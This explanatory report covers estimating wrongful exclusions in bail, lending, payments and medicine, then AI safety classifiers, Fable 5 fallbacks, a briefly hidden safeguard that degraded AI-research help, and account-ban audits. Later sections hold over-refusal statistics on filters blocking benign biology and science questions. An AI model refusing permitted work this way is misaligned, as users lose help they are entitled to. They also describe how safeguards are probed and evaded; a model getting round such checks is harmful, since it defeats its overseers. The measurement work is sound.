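If a judge released every defendant, we could count how many failed, which is the missing number in the formula. No judge does this, but *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates what the count would have been in New York City, using 595,186 cases that 268 judges decided between 2008 and 2013. The courts assigned judges to shifts by rota, so judges working at similar times and places received similar defendants.

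For each judge, Arnold and colleagues calculated the share of defendants released and the share of those released who then missed court or were rearrested before their case ended. More lenient judges generally had higher rates of this misconduct. Arnold and colleagues drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

They wanted to measure racial discrimination, but their figures also give a rough estimate of the share of detentions that were wrongful. Judges detained 23.3% of white defendants, and 20.4% of all white defendants were released and then misbehaved. The straight line predicts that 33.8% would misbehave if judges released everyone, so the other 13.4% must be detained defendants who would have misbehaved. That leaves 9.9% of white defendants who were detained but would have behaved, which makes 42% of the detentions wrongful. This estimate changes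 with the shape of the line.

| Line through the judges' results | Misconduct if everyone were released, white | Misconduct if everyone were released, Black | Wrongful share of detentions, white | Wrongful share of detentions, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 33.8% | 40.0% | 42% | 45% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 51% | 47% |
| Local linear (fitted mainly to the most lenient judges) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 39% | 33% |
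| None (bounds from citywide totals) | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

All three lines suggest that between a third and a half of detentions were of people who would have behaved if released. Detentions here include people who stayed in jail because they did not pay bail. The 51% estimate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, even with so many cases.

The local linear estimates also show why an analyst should report more than one error rate. Among detained defendants, 33% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were wrongly detained. But among defendants who would have behaved if released, judges detained about 18% of Black defendants, compared with 14% of white defendants. Arnold and colleagues conclude that at least 62% of the racial gap in release rates came from judges treating Black and white defendants differently when they had the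 same potential for misconduct.

Extrapolation requires the line to keep its shape beyond the most lenient judges, but it does not require lenient judges to release everyone whom strict judges would. In a simple model that Arnold and colleagues describe, a straight line is correct if strict and lenient judges are, on average, equally good at recognising risky defendants. If the most lenient judges are also the least careful, a straight line may give a wrong estimate.

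Arnold and colleagues tested the method on a risk score calculated from recorded characteristics, which they knew for detained defendants too. The local linear estimate was consistent with the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is encouraging, but the test cannot check for errors caused by unrecorded things judges saw in court.

The method also needs many judges with many cases each. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) could not use it because too few judges had handled enough cases with immigrant defendants. Small groups, whose treatment may be of most concern, are therefore the hardest to study this way. Where there are enough judges, the same variation among them can help correct a model as well as audit it. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) reports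 that using this variation to adjust for unseen outcomes made an algorithm's predictions more accurate.

### Using a rate known from elsewhere

Sometimes the total number of failures is available from another source. In the example of officials A and B, suppose earlier research shows that 10% of all applicants would fail. The formula then gives 300 + 42 − 100 = 242 wrongful exclusions for A, or 81% of A's exclusions, and 100 + 72 − 100 = 72 for B, or 72%. If the true rate is 12%, the shares fall to 74% for A and 52% for B. The same error in the failure rate affects B's share more because B excludes fewer people.

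*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses this idea to study breast cancer among 54,746 women aged 45 or under in a British research database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. From these figures alone, the rate among the other women could be anything from 0 to 100%. Balachandar and colleagues took the overall rate to be 2%, based on published statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among the women who had no mammogram (0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × 1% ≈ 2%).

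The outside rate has to describe the same population as the decisions being checked. National figures may not fit people who volunteered for a research database, and the default rate of all borrowers may not fit one lender's applicants.

Analysts can also estimate how much fraud goes unrecorded if they know the true rate for one type of case. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) assumes that the same proportion of fraud goes unrecorded in every type of transaction. If one type is always fraudulent, but only 72% of its cases are recorded as fraud, then 28% of all fraud goes unrecorded. If the analyst knows only that at least 90% of that type is fraudulent, the unrecorded proportion is between 20% (1 − 0.72 / 0.90) and 28%.

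That result concerns missed fraud, but an operator could apply similar arithmetic to wrongful exclusions. Suppose a software fault wrongly bans 500 people whom the operator can identify, and 60 of them had already won appeals. If the same share, 12%, of all wrongly banned people win appeals, 3,600 successful appeals imply 30,000 wrongful bans. The estimate will be too low if this fault was unusually easy to notice or prove.

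### Filling in outcomes from similar people

A lender with only one decision-maker can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from accepted applicants who resemble them.

| Recorded income | Accepted | Accepted and defaulted | Refused | Expected defaults among the refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 800 | 40 (5%) | 100 | 5 |
| Irregular | 200 | 40 (20%) | 300 | 60 |

If refused applicants would default as often as accepted applicants with the same kind of income, 65 of the 400 would default and 335 (84%) would repay. Statisticians call filling in missing outcomes this way imputation. Applying the accepted applicants' overall default rate of 8% would put repayment at 92%, which is too high because applicants with irregular incomes default more often and make up a larger share of those refused.

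Reweighting gives the same answer here. Each accepted applicant with a steady income stands for 100 / 800 = 0.125 refused applicants, and each with an irregular income for 300 / 200 = 1.5. The weighted number of defaults is 40 × 0.125 + 40 × 1.5 = 65. With dozens of characteristics, imputation needs a model of who defaults and reweighting needs a model of whom the lender accepts, so the two methods can give different answers.

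*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives two conditions under which such methods can measure an algorithm's accuracy and fairness exactly. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those admitted and those excluded must have the same distribution of outcomes, and people with every combination of those characteristics must have some chance of admission. If the analyst assumes nothing about how people were selected, the data can only put bounds on accuracy and fairness. Those bounds can still be enough to justify changing the algorithm. The paper shows that, for particular measures of accuracy and fairness, the data sometimes reveal an alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

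The first condition fails when decisions depend on unrecorded information. If a loan officer refuses applicants who give evasive answers, those applicants are probably riskier than accepted applicants with the same recorded information. The lender's data look the same whether or not the officer's judgment predicts default.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) handles this by setting a limit, Γ, on how far hidden and observed outcomes can differ. If Γ is 3, the odds of default among refused applicants are between a third and three times the odds among accepted applicants with the same record. The results for the lender in the example are as follows.

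| Γ | Share of refused applicants who would have repaid |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 84% |
| 2 | 73% to 91% |
| 3 | 64% to 94% |
| 5 | 53% to 96% |

The lender has to choose Γ using evidence from outside these data, such as an earlier trial. It can also calculate how large Γ must be to overturn a conclusion. Here, the conclusion that most refused applicants would have repaid holds until Γ reaches nearly six, which would require the officer to be very good at spotting risks that the file does not show.

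The second condition fails when the organisation always excludes a certain kind of person. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If courts release none of them, there are no similar released defendants to reweight, however complete the records are.

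De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating a decision as correct when experts would almost always make the same one. This may help to train a model, but it can't measure wrongful exclusions because it assumes there are none among those decisions. They leave for future work the possibility that experts agree because they share a bias. According to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, medical researchers very often assume that past decisions were correct. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares nine ways of filling in missing court outcomes and describes the assumptions behind each, which nobody can verify from the data.

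### A virtual control group for blocked payments

Tocker's "virtual control group" applies these methods to fraud control. The company trains a model on approved payments to predict fraud. For each blocked payment, it finds the ten approved payments with the closest predicted risk and uses their average fraud rate to estimate the chance that the blocked payment was fraudulent. The average of these estimates over all blocked payments is the estimated share that were fraudulent, and the remainder is the estimated share that were wrongly blocked.

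Tocker tested several such methods on simulated data and on a public set of 284,807 card transactions with known outcomes. In the second test, an invented rule "blocked" the 100 riskiest transactions, and Tocker used each method to estimate how many were fraudulent.

| Method | Average error in simulations, correct model | Average error on card transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of the blocked payments | 1.7 points | 5.1 points |
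| Matching to ten payments with similar predicted risk | 2.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Reweighting approved payments | 10.7 points | 8.8 points |
| Matching to one payment with a similar chance of being blocked | 44.3 points | 9.8 points |

The card results may be unreliable. For four of the six methods tested, Tocker reports a root-mean-square error smaller than the average absolute error, which is mathematically impossible.

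Reweighting and matching on the chance of being blocked did badly because a fixed rule blocks every payment above its limit and none below it. No approved payment therefore had the same chance of being blocked as a blocked one. Predicting fraud directly avoids that comparison, but the model then has to extrapolate from safer payments to riskier ones. When the simulated model had the wrong form, the 95% intervals around its average prediction contained the truth only 72% of the time.

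The method assumes that the company knows everything its blocking rule used. That is reasonable when the rule is automatic, but not when staff also review payments. If a reviewer blocks a payment because the customer sounded coached on the phone, the ten matched payments will probably be safer than the blocked one, and the company will overestimate its wrongful blocks.

### Verification bias in medicine

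For decades, medical researchers have corrected for selective checking. Suppose a quick test flags 300 of 1,000 patients as ill. Doctors send 240 of the flagged patients for the definitive test, but only 70 of the other 700.

| Quick test | Patients | Sent for definitive test | Found ill | Estimated ill, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 240 | 180 (75%) | 225 |
| Not flagged | 700 | 70 | 14 (20%) | 140 |

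The quick test had flagged 60 of the 116 patients whom the definitive test showed to be healthy, which suggests a false positive rate of 52%. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that takes the rate of illness among checked patients and applies it to everyone with the same quick-test result. By this calculation, 635 of the 1,000 patients were healthy and the quick test flagged 75 of them, a false positive rate of 12%. The correction also lowers the estimated share of ill patients the quick test caught, from 93% to 62%.

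The correction assumes that doctors chose whom to check using only the quick test and other recorded facts. If they also picked out patients who looked unwell, the 20% is too high for the patients they did not check. The correction also needs some checked patients in both rows. A bank that refuses everyone it flags has no outcomes in the first row to scale up.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows how badly unrecorded information can distort a model's predictions. It tested three AI models trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whose arteries doctors had examined by catheter. A model's score is how often it ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 at predicting who would need a stent or bypass. Among patients who had neither a catheter examination nor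 a stress test, they scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance, at predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days.

The study's explanation is that doctors often test a patient with a normal ECG because of something else, such as worrying symptoms. Those patients are more likely to be ill than most people with normal ECGs, so a model trained on them can learn to treat a normal ECG as a danger sign. In a simulation, reweighting by the ECG alone did not prevent this reversal, but reweighting by the true chance of being tested, which also reflected what only the doctors knew, prevented it.

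The two scores measure different outcomes, so they are not directly comparable. But models trained to recognise types of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same 30-day outcome in the untested patients, so ECGs did contain useful information about that outcome. A lender that uses accepted applicants to predict how refused ones would behave could make a similar mistake and rank the refused applicants in the wrong order.

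### When one fixed rule decides every case

Replacing many officials with one automated rule removes the disagreements that leniency comparisons depend on. If the system blocks every score above 50, no case above 50 has an outcome. An organisation that plans to automate should therefore compare its officials before it does so and keep records of who decided each case and how cases were assigned.

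D'Amour points out that automated systems have an advantage over human officials, because an analyst can rerun them on old cases. A company can check how last year's model would have scored today's payments, whereas nobody can find out how one official would have decided another's cases. Changes to an automated system are therefore useful as evidence.

Suppose a company blocks 10,000 payments a month that score above 50, then raises the limit to 60. In the next month it lets through 3,000 payments that score from 51 to 60, and 1,500 turn out to be legitimate. If the earlier payments were similar, at least 15% of the old blocks were wrongful. The share could be as high as 85%, because the other 7,000 blocked payments scored above 60 and all of them could have been legitimate.

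Everyone who passed the old limit also passes the new one, so there is no disagreement about who is risky. The weak point is that the two months may differ, because thieves may notice the change or honest customers may buy more before a holiday. The company admitted payments that scored from 41 to 50 in both months, so it can compare their fraud rates. A shift would suggest that the months are not comparable.

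Before a company lowers a limit, it should record what share of past payments in the range it is about to block were legitimate, because it will see no more outcomes in that range.

A new version of the model may change which cases the system excludes without changing how many. Suppose two versions each exclude 5,000 of every 100,000 cases, with 3,500 excluded by both.

| | Old version admits | Old version excludes |
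|---|---|---|
| New version admits | 93,500 cases, outcomes seen before and after the change | 1,500 cases, outcomes seen after the change (1,050 did well) |
| New version excludes | 1,500 cases, outcomes seen before the change (600 did well) | 3,500 cases, outcomes never seen |

Between 21% and 91% of the old version's exclusions are wrongful, compared with between 12% and 82% of the new version's. But if the cases before and after the change were alike, the new version makes exactly 450 fewer wrongful exclusions per 100,000 cases, so the company can show that the system has improved without knowing how many mistakes it still makes.

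To make this comparison, the company has to keep the old version working and store the inputs as they were at the time of each decision. It should also leave out any cases used to train the new version, because the new version may do unusually well on them. Using more versions can reduce the number of cases with no outcomes, but only if their decisions differ.

If the system never changes, the cases just below the limit are the best remaining evidence. Suppose the fraud rate rises by two percentage points with each point of the score and reaches 42% at a score of 49. The company can then reasonably estimate that 46% of payments scoring 51 are fraudulent and 54% are legitimate. Arnold and colleagues compare their own extrapolation across judges to this kind of estimate near a cut-off.

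The estimate becomes less reliable further from the limit. The same line predicts that 84% of payments scoring 70 are fraudulent, which may be true, and 104% of those scoring 80, which is impossible. The company should apply the result only to blocks close to the limit, and first check for an unusual number of payments just below it, which could come from thieves avoiding the block.

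## Measuring wrongful blocks and bans in AI services

AI companies, like payment companies, use automated filters to decide what to let through. The filter is usually a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask the main model and what the model answers. It scores each exchange for how harmful it looks, and the company chooses the score at which to step in. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a two-stage system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

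Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows what can happen to a flagged request. In Anthropic's own apps, most flagged requests go to a less capable fallback model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning now get no fallback. A company can also count flags against an account and ban it if they accumulate.

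### Why a fallback rate is not an error rate

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and wrongful triggers. If a million sessions included 50,000 with a fallback, any number of those, from none to all, could have been wrongful. But if nearly all sessions are harmless, the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless sessions with a wrongful fallback, can be at most about 5%.

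The rate also depends on whether it counts conversations or requests. Suppose 1,000 conversations have ten requests each, and the filter flags the third request in 50 of them. The app sends the flagged request to the weaker model and stays on that model unless the user switches back. The filter has acted in 5% of conversations and on 0.5% of requests, but if no one switches back, the weaker model has answered 4% of requests. The 0.05% refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for production traffic therefore can't be compared directly with Fable's 5% of sessions.

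Developers can easily undercount fallbacks in their own software. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a marker appears in the response when the model switches, but not in later responses that come straight from the weaker model. Developers have to check the usage record to find those. A refusal also returns the status code for a successful request, so a monitor that checks only for error codes will miss it.

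An average can also hide a concentration of blocks in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable twice, once using Opus's answers to blocked questions and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Only blocked questions could change the score, so the filter must have blocked at least 37.6% of those science questions.

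### Counting benign requests blocked on purpose

Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that someone could use Fable to help develop a biological weapon. Refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic knew the filter would stop many legitimate users and calls these blocks false positives.

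An auditor can't judge such blocks without a written standard. If "safe" means whatever the deployed classifier does not flag, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) observes it does in practice, then no block could be wrongful.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published a standard that an auditor could use. It divides requests into four classes:

| Class | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
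| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

"Dual use" means both attackers and defenders could benefit. The blocks in the last two rows come largely from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the classifier to stop requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

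Suppose reviewers check 1,000 biology fallbacks from launch. They find 300 requests that were dangerous or could have been, 600 ordinary biology questions, and 100 questions that had nothing to do with biology. The share of wrongful fallbacks is 10% if the standard is the company's own decision to block biology, and 70% if the standard is whether the request was harmless. A good report would give both figures, because the user loses the same thing in either case but the remedies differ. Fixing the 100 unrelated cases requires a more accurate classifier, while fixing the 600 ordinary biology cases requires a narrower rule.

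On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If Anthropic tested the old and new filters on the same requests, and the requests that only the new filter let through were benign, at least 85% of the old fallbacks in the tests were unnecessary. Some of the remaining 15% may also have been benign, and Anthropic expects some false positives to continue. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks by design.

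The cybersecurity filter, by contrast, had become stricter a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks a reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Any error rate reported for Fable therefore needs to include the date it was measured and the subject it covers.

### Safeguards that users could not see

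Fable originally had one safeguard that gave users no notice. It applied to requests for help in developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to Anthropic's original description, reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

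Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers objected within hours. Some opposed any limit on AI research, and others objected mainly to the secrecy. Anthropic soon apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback. In its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

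The statement also explained why Anthropic had kept the safeguard hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard to find ways around it, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. An invisible one could have a narrower target, which Anthropic said let it launch quickly "with very few false positives". After the change, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters.

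Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim of very few false positives. Users who don't know about a decision can't appeal it, so with no appeals the wrongful share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that user reports had helped Anthropic improve earlier filters, and that silence would remove this source of correction. After the change, a reader commented on the essay that they had been switched to a weaker model while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The weaker model's work was so good that the reader would not have noticed the switch without being told.

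Silence also makes outside testing much harder. A tester can reveal a visible block with one harmless question. To detect a hidden fall in the success rate from 80% to 60%, a tester would need to run about 80 tasks on the weakened model and 80 on the full one, and would still have a one-in-five chance of missing it. Most testers had no access to a version of Fable without the safeguard. Anthropic could have reviewed a random sample of its own logs, but the public would have had to rely on the company to do so and to publish the result.

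Complaints would probably rise after such a safeguard became visible, even if its error rate stayed the same. A company should not treat that rise as evidence that the safeguard has become worse.

### What is easier than in welfare or lending

A blocked request usually contains most of what a reviewer needs to judge whether the block was wrong, whereas a refused loan application can't show whether the borrower would have repaid. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, and logs any access by staff. Reviewers could therefore read a random sample of blocked requests, drawn before the records expire. The sample would have to include any files or search results the model had read, because these can also trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

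The same help page shows that Anthropic already has some error estimates. The company charges for certain blocked requests involving biology, AI development or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. The page does not give the rates.

A company can also test a new filter without letting it block anyone. In a shadow deployment, the new filter runs beside the old one and only records what it would have done. Reviewers can then focus on the requests that the two filters treat differently. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow deployment as usually the first step in introducing a model.

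Suppose the old filter blocks 10,000 of a million requests and the new one would block 4,000, including 3,000 that the old one also blocks. Reviewers check 300 of the 7,000 requests that only the old filter blocks and 300 of the 1,000 that only the new one would block.

| | Requests | Benign in sample of 300 | Estimated benign | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old filter blocks | 7,000 | 270 (90%) | 6,300 | 700 |
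| Only the new filter blocks | 1,000 | 120 (40%) | 400 | 600 |

The new filter would make about 5,900 fewer wrongful blocks, with a margin of error of about 240. It would also let through about 100 more harmful requests, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. To estimate the new filter's total wrongful blocks, reviewers would also need to check a sample of the 3,000 requests that both filters block.

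*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a system that checks the work of AI agents. On its first silent run, one rule mistook repeated star ratings for a sign of fabricated text. The fault affected about ten sources and would have recurred every day, but the developers corrected it before the rule could affect real work. The system then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. If those days were typical, we can be 95% confident only that false alarms occur on no more than about one day in nine.

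A silent test can't show how people will react to the new filter, since users rephrase requests and attackers learn what gets through. The test may also lack evidence about requests that the old filter blocked before the model answered, because a new filter that checks answers would have none to check.

Some companies use a second model to release people whom the first has flagged. *SIRF* (2026) reports that, on one online service, the number of legitimate users recovered this way equaled 20% of an older model's false positives. For compliance reasons, the paper leaves out total numbers and confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how many legitimate users remained restricted.

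Outsiders can measure wrongful blocks by sending harmless questions and counting how many are blocked. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable's filter blocked all 15 questions in school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. By comparison, Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

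The overall block rate of 36% (43 of 120 questions) depends on which subjects were chosen, so it does not estimate how often a typical user would be blocked. The school biology result is much more informative. If its 15 questions were typical, the filter was blocking at least 82% of school biology questions, with 95% confidence. But the test used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection. The gap between school biology and virology could also be due to chance.

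Anyone could repeat these questions after an update to check Anthropic's 85% figure independently. The tester should use several accounts, because results may depend on who is asking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company uses signals of an account's trustworthiness to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and 5.5.

### What is harder

Storing requests for review can deter the people whose requests an auditor wants to study. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because it did not want Anthropic to retain its private questions. If a company promises not to keep some customers' data, reviewers can't sample those customers' blocked requests. An automated reviewer could check the requests before deletion and keep only a count of wrongful blocks, but someone would have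 to measure its accuracy on other data.

Even a complete request may not reveal the user's intent. According to Anthropic's cybersecurity rules, legitimate and harmful uses can differ only in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Reviewers should record such cases separately instead of guessing. If 500 of 1,000 blocked requests are clearly benign, 300 are clearly harmful and 200 depend on who sent them, the wrongful share of blocks is between 50% and 70%. The company could narrow this range by asking a random sample of the users who sent those 200 requests for proof of their work, though some would not reply.

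People also stop asking, just as blocked customers stop trying to pay. If half of the users who ask about biology go to a competitor, the number of biology fallbacks halves even though the filter hasn't changed. The company can check for this by comparing the trend in biology questions with the trend in subjects the filter doesn't affect.

A randomised holdout is too dangerous for requests that could help someone build a biological weapon. It would also provide little evidence, because an AI company may never learn what someone did with an answer about a virus, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid.

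Vetted users are a safer source of evidence. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to models with fewer restrictions on biology. The company could run its ordinary filter on their requests without blocking any, and count how often the filter would have blocked legitimate research. The result might not hold for students or independent researchers, whose work may differ from that of approved organisations.

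### Designing an audit of account bans

Bans need an audit more urgently than fallbacks because a banned user loses the whole service. Anthropic's appeal figures for the first half of 2026 are consistent with between 0.37% and 96.9% of bans being wrongful. Auditing a random sample of 1,000 bans could narrow that range to a few percentage points.

The list should contain every ban in the period, including those the company has since reversed. It should also link accounts that appear to belong to the same person, so that the auditor can count people as well as bans. As with blocked payments, the share of bans that were wrongful can be very different from the share of banned people who were wrongly banned.

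The auditor then divides the list by the reason for the ban. In the example below, a service has banned a million accounts and reviewers check 1,000 of them.

| Reason for ban | Bans | Reviewed | Found wrongful | Estimated wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or mass-created account | 800,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 8,000 |
| Unsupported location | 120,000 | 250 | 25 (10%) | 12,000 |
| User apparently under 18 | 50,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 15,000 |
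| Harmful use | 30,000 | 250 | 50 (20%) | 6,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | 41,000 |

The estimated wrongful share is 4.1%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, or 11,000 bans. A simple random sample would have been almost as precise overall, with a margin of 1.2 points. But it would have included only about 30 bans for harmful use, leaving a margin of 14 points for that group. Reviewing 250 harmful-use bans reduces that margin to 5 points.

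Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the fake accounts, where each error reviewers find represents 2,667 bans. If reviewers mistakenly reject 1% of correct bans, those mistakes alone could account for all three errors found in that group. A second panel should therefore recheck every apparent error there, along with a random sample of the bans reviewers confirmed.

Reviewers need the conversations that led to the ban, the rules in force at the time and the account's earlier warnings. They also need login records, because someone may have stolen the account and used it to break the rules. Before the review begins, the auditor should decide whether banning the owner of a stolen account counts as wrongful. In disputes over age or location, the records may contain only the weak signals that caused the ban. In that case, the auditor should contact the user and accept proof through a route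 that does not require access to the banned account.

If the service deletes conversations after 30 days, the auditor can't wait until the end of the year to draw the sample. The company should select bans at random on the day it makes them and preserve the evidence for those accounts alone. The files should also include some accounts the company investigated but did not ban, so reviewers can't tell what the original decision was.

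### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would give AI more power to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into people who say they lost accounts wrongly. Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. Meta restored them only after the newspaper intervened.

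More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Neither the petition nor the individual cases can show how often Meta's new moderation system is wrong. Meta says its older tools banned all five accounts that the Guardian raised. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. But closer monitoring could explain some of the increase, and nobody has established how many of the takedowns involved AI.

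Meta says in its defence that, in its own tests, the newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. If "mistakes" means both missed violations and wrongful removals, the claim could be true even as the number of wrongful removals rises, because a larger fall in missed violations would still reduce the total.

| | Violations found | Violations missed | Wrongful removals | All mistakes |
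|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| AI | 88,000 | 12,000 | 22,800 | 34,800 |

The AI finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 14% more wrongful removals. If "mistakes" meant only wrongful removals, a 13% reduction would help innocent users by cutting those removals from 20,000 to 17,400.

If the AI's error rate is 13% lower than humans' but it makes 50% more decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by about 30%. Unnamed employees told the Guardian that the system could spread mistakes more widely because of its speed, and that it performs poorly in languages other than English. If 90% of the human mistakes were in English, and the AI cut those by 20% but increased the rest by 50%, the total would still fall by 13%.

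Outsiders could assess the claim only if Meta defined a mistake and published separate counts of wrongful removals and missed violations, for AI and human reviewers judging the same random sample of cases. Meta would also have to disclose the sample size, who decided the correct answers, and whether those people knew which decisions came from AI. It should report results for deleted accounts separately from those for deleted posts, and break the results down by language.

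Even a fair test of the new AI against humans would leave out the older automated tools that Meta blames for the five bans, and users are subject to the whole system, including its appeals. Meta could measure the effect of the change by having independent reviewers check random samples of account removals from before and after March 2026, and by publishing the total number of removals in each period.

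## Setting up continuous monitoring

An organisation can make a before-and-after comparison like the one Meta needs only if it has kept evidence from the earlier period. A monitoring programme collects evidence continuously, including before anyone knows what questions it will be used to answer.

### The programme in order

The log comes first because every later step depends on it. For each exclusion, the system should record the date, the person or account, the stated reason, the score, the cutoff at the time, the version of the system and the data it used. Staff should add later events, such as an appeal or a reversal, as new entries and leave the original decision unchanged. The log should also include cases that end without a decision, such as abandoned forms and missed interviews, since some of them may be wrongful exclusions.

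The organisation then needs a lawful way to reach people after excluding them. Before launch, it should establish its legal basis for keeping contact details, tell applicants that it may contact them to check its decisions, and set a date for deleting the details. It also needs to send messages somewhere the person can still read them, so an in-app notice won't work for someone banned from the app.

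The next step is to review a random sample of exclusions on an ongoing basis. The system can give each exclusion a random number between 0 and 1 and send every case below 0.012 to reviewers. This selects about 1.2%, or 600 out of 50,000, spread over the year. The system should save the evidence for these cases immediately. Staff who handle ordinary appeals should not know which cases are in the sample, or they may treat those people more carefully than the rest.

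If wrongful admissions cause only small losses and the organisation can compensate whoever bears them, it should add a small permanent holdout, with a written limit on monthly losses. It should count appeals every week by reason, region and system version, and investigate any sudden rise. Once a year, investigators should trace some of the people whose exclusions the reviewers confirmed, using records that neither the system nor the reviewers had. This can expose mistakes that both made.

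Someone with the authority to stop the system should decide in advance what result would make them stop it. The UK Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026) advises government teams to write a test plan and use the findings to decide whether to continue, change, pause, expand or stop. For example, an agency might commit to pausing any new version if the whole confidence interval for its wrongful share is above 20%.

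Few organisations need every method. The choice depends mainly on whether a reviewer can tell if an exclusion was wrong, and whether the organisation can safely let through some people it would otherwise exclude. How useful appeals will be depends on whether excluded people know about the decision.

| Can review find the truth? | Can anyone be let through? | Example | Main method | If excluded people know | If they do not know |
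|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Benefit payments | Random audit, with a small holdout that keeps paying people during checks | Use appeals as an alarm | Contact a random sample |
| Yes | No | Blocked requests about dangerous biology | Random audit | Use appeals as an alarm | Audit more cases, since there will be no alarm |
| No | Yes | Small loans, card payments | Randomised holdout | Use complaints as an alarm | Trace later attempts |
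| No | No | Detention before trial | Comparison of decision-makers, versions or places, reported as bounds | Use appeals to find faulty records | Survey the people who should have been admitted |

### One system over a year

Suppose a benefit agency's software stops 50,000 payments in a year. People appeal against 2,000 of these decisions (4%), and the agency reverses 1,000. Reviewers check a random sample of 600 and find 90 wrongful exclusions.

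| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from appeals | 1,000 / 50,000 | 2% |
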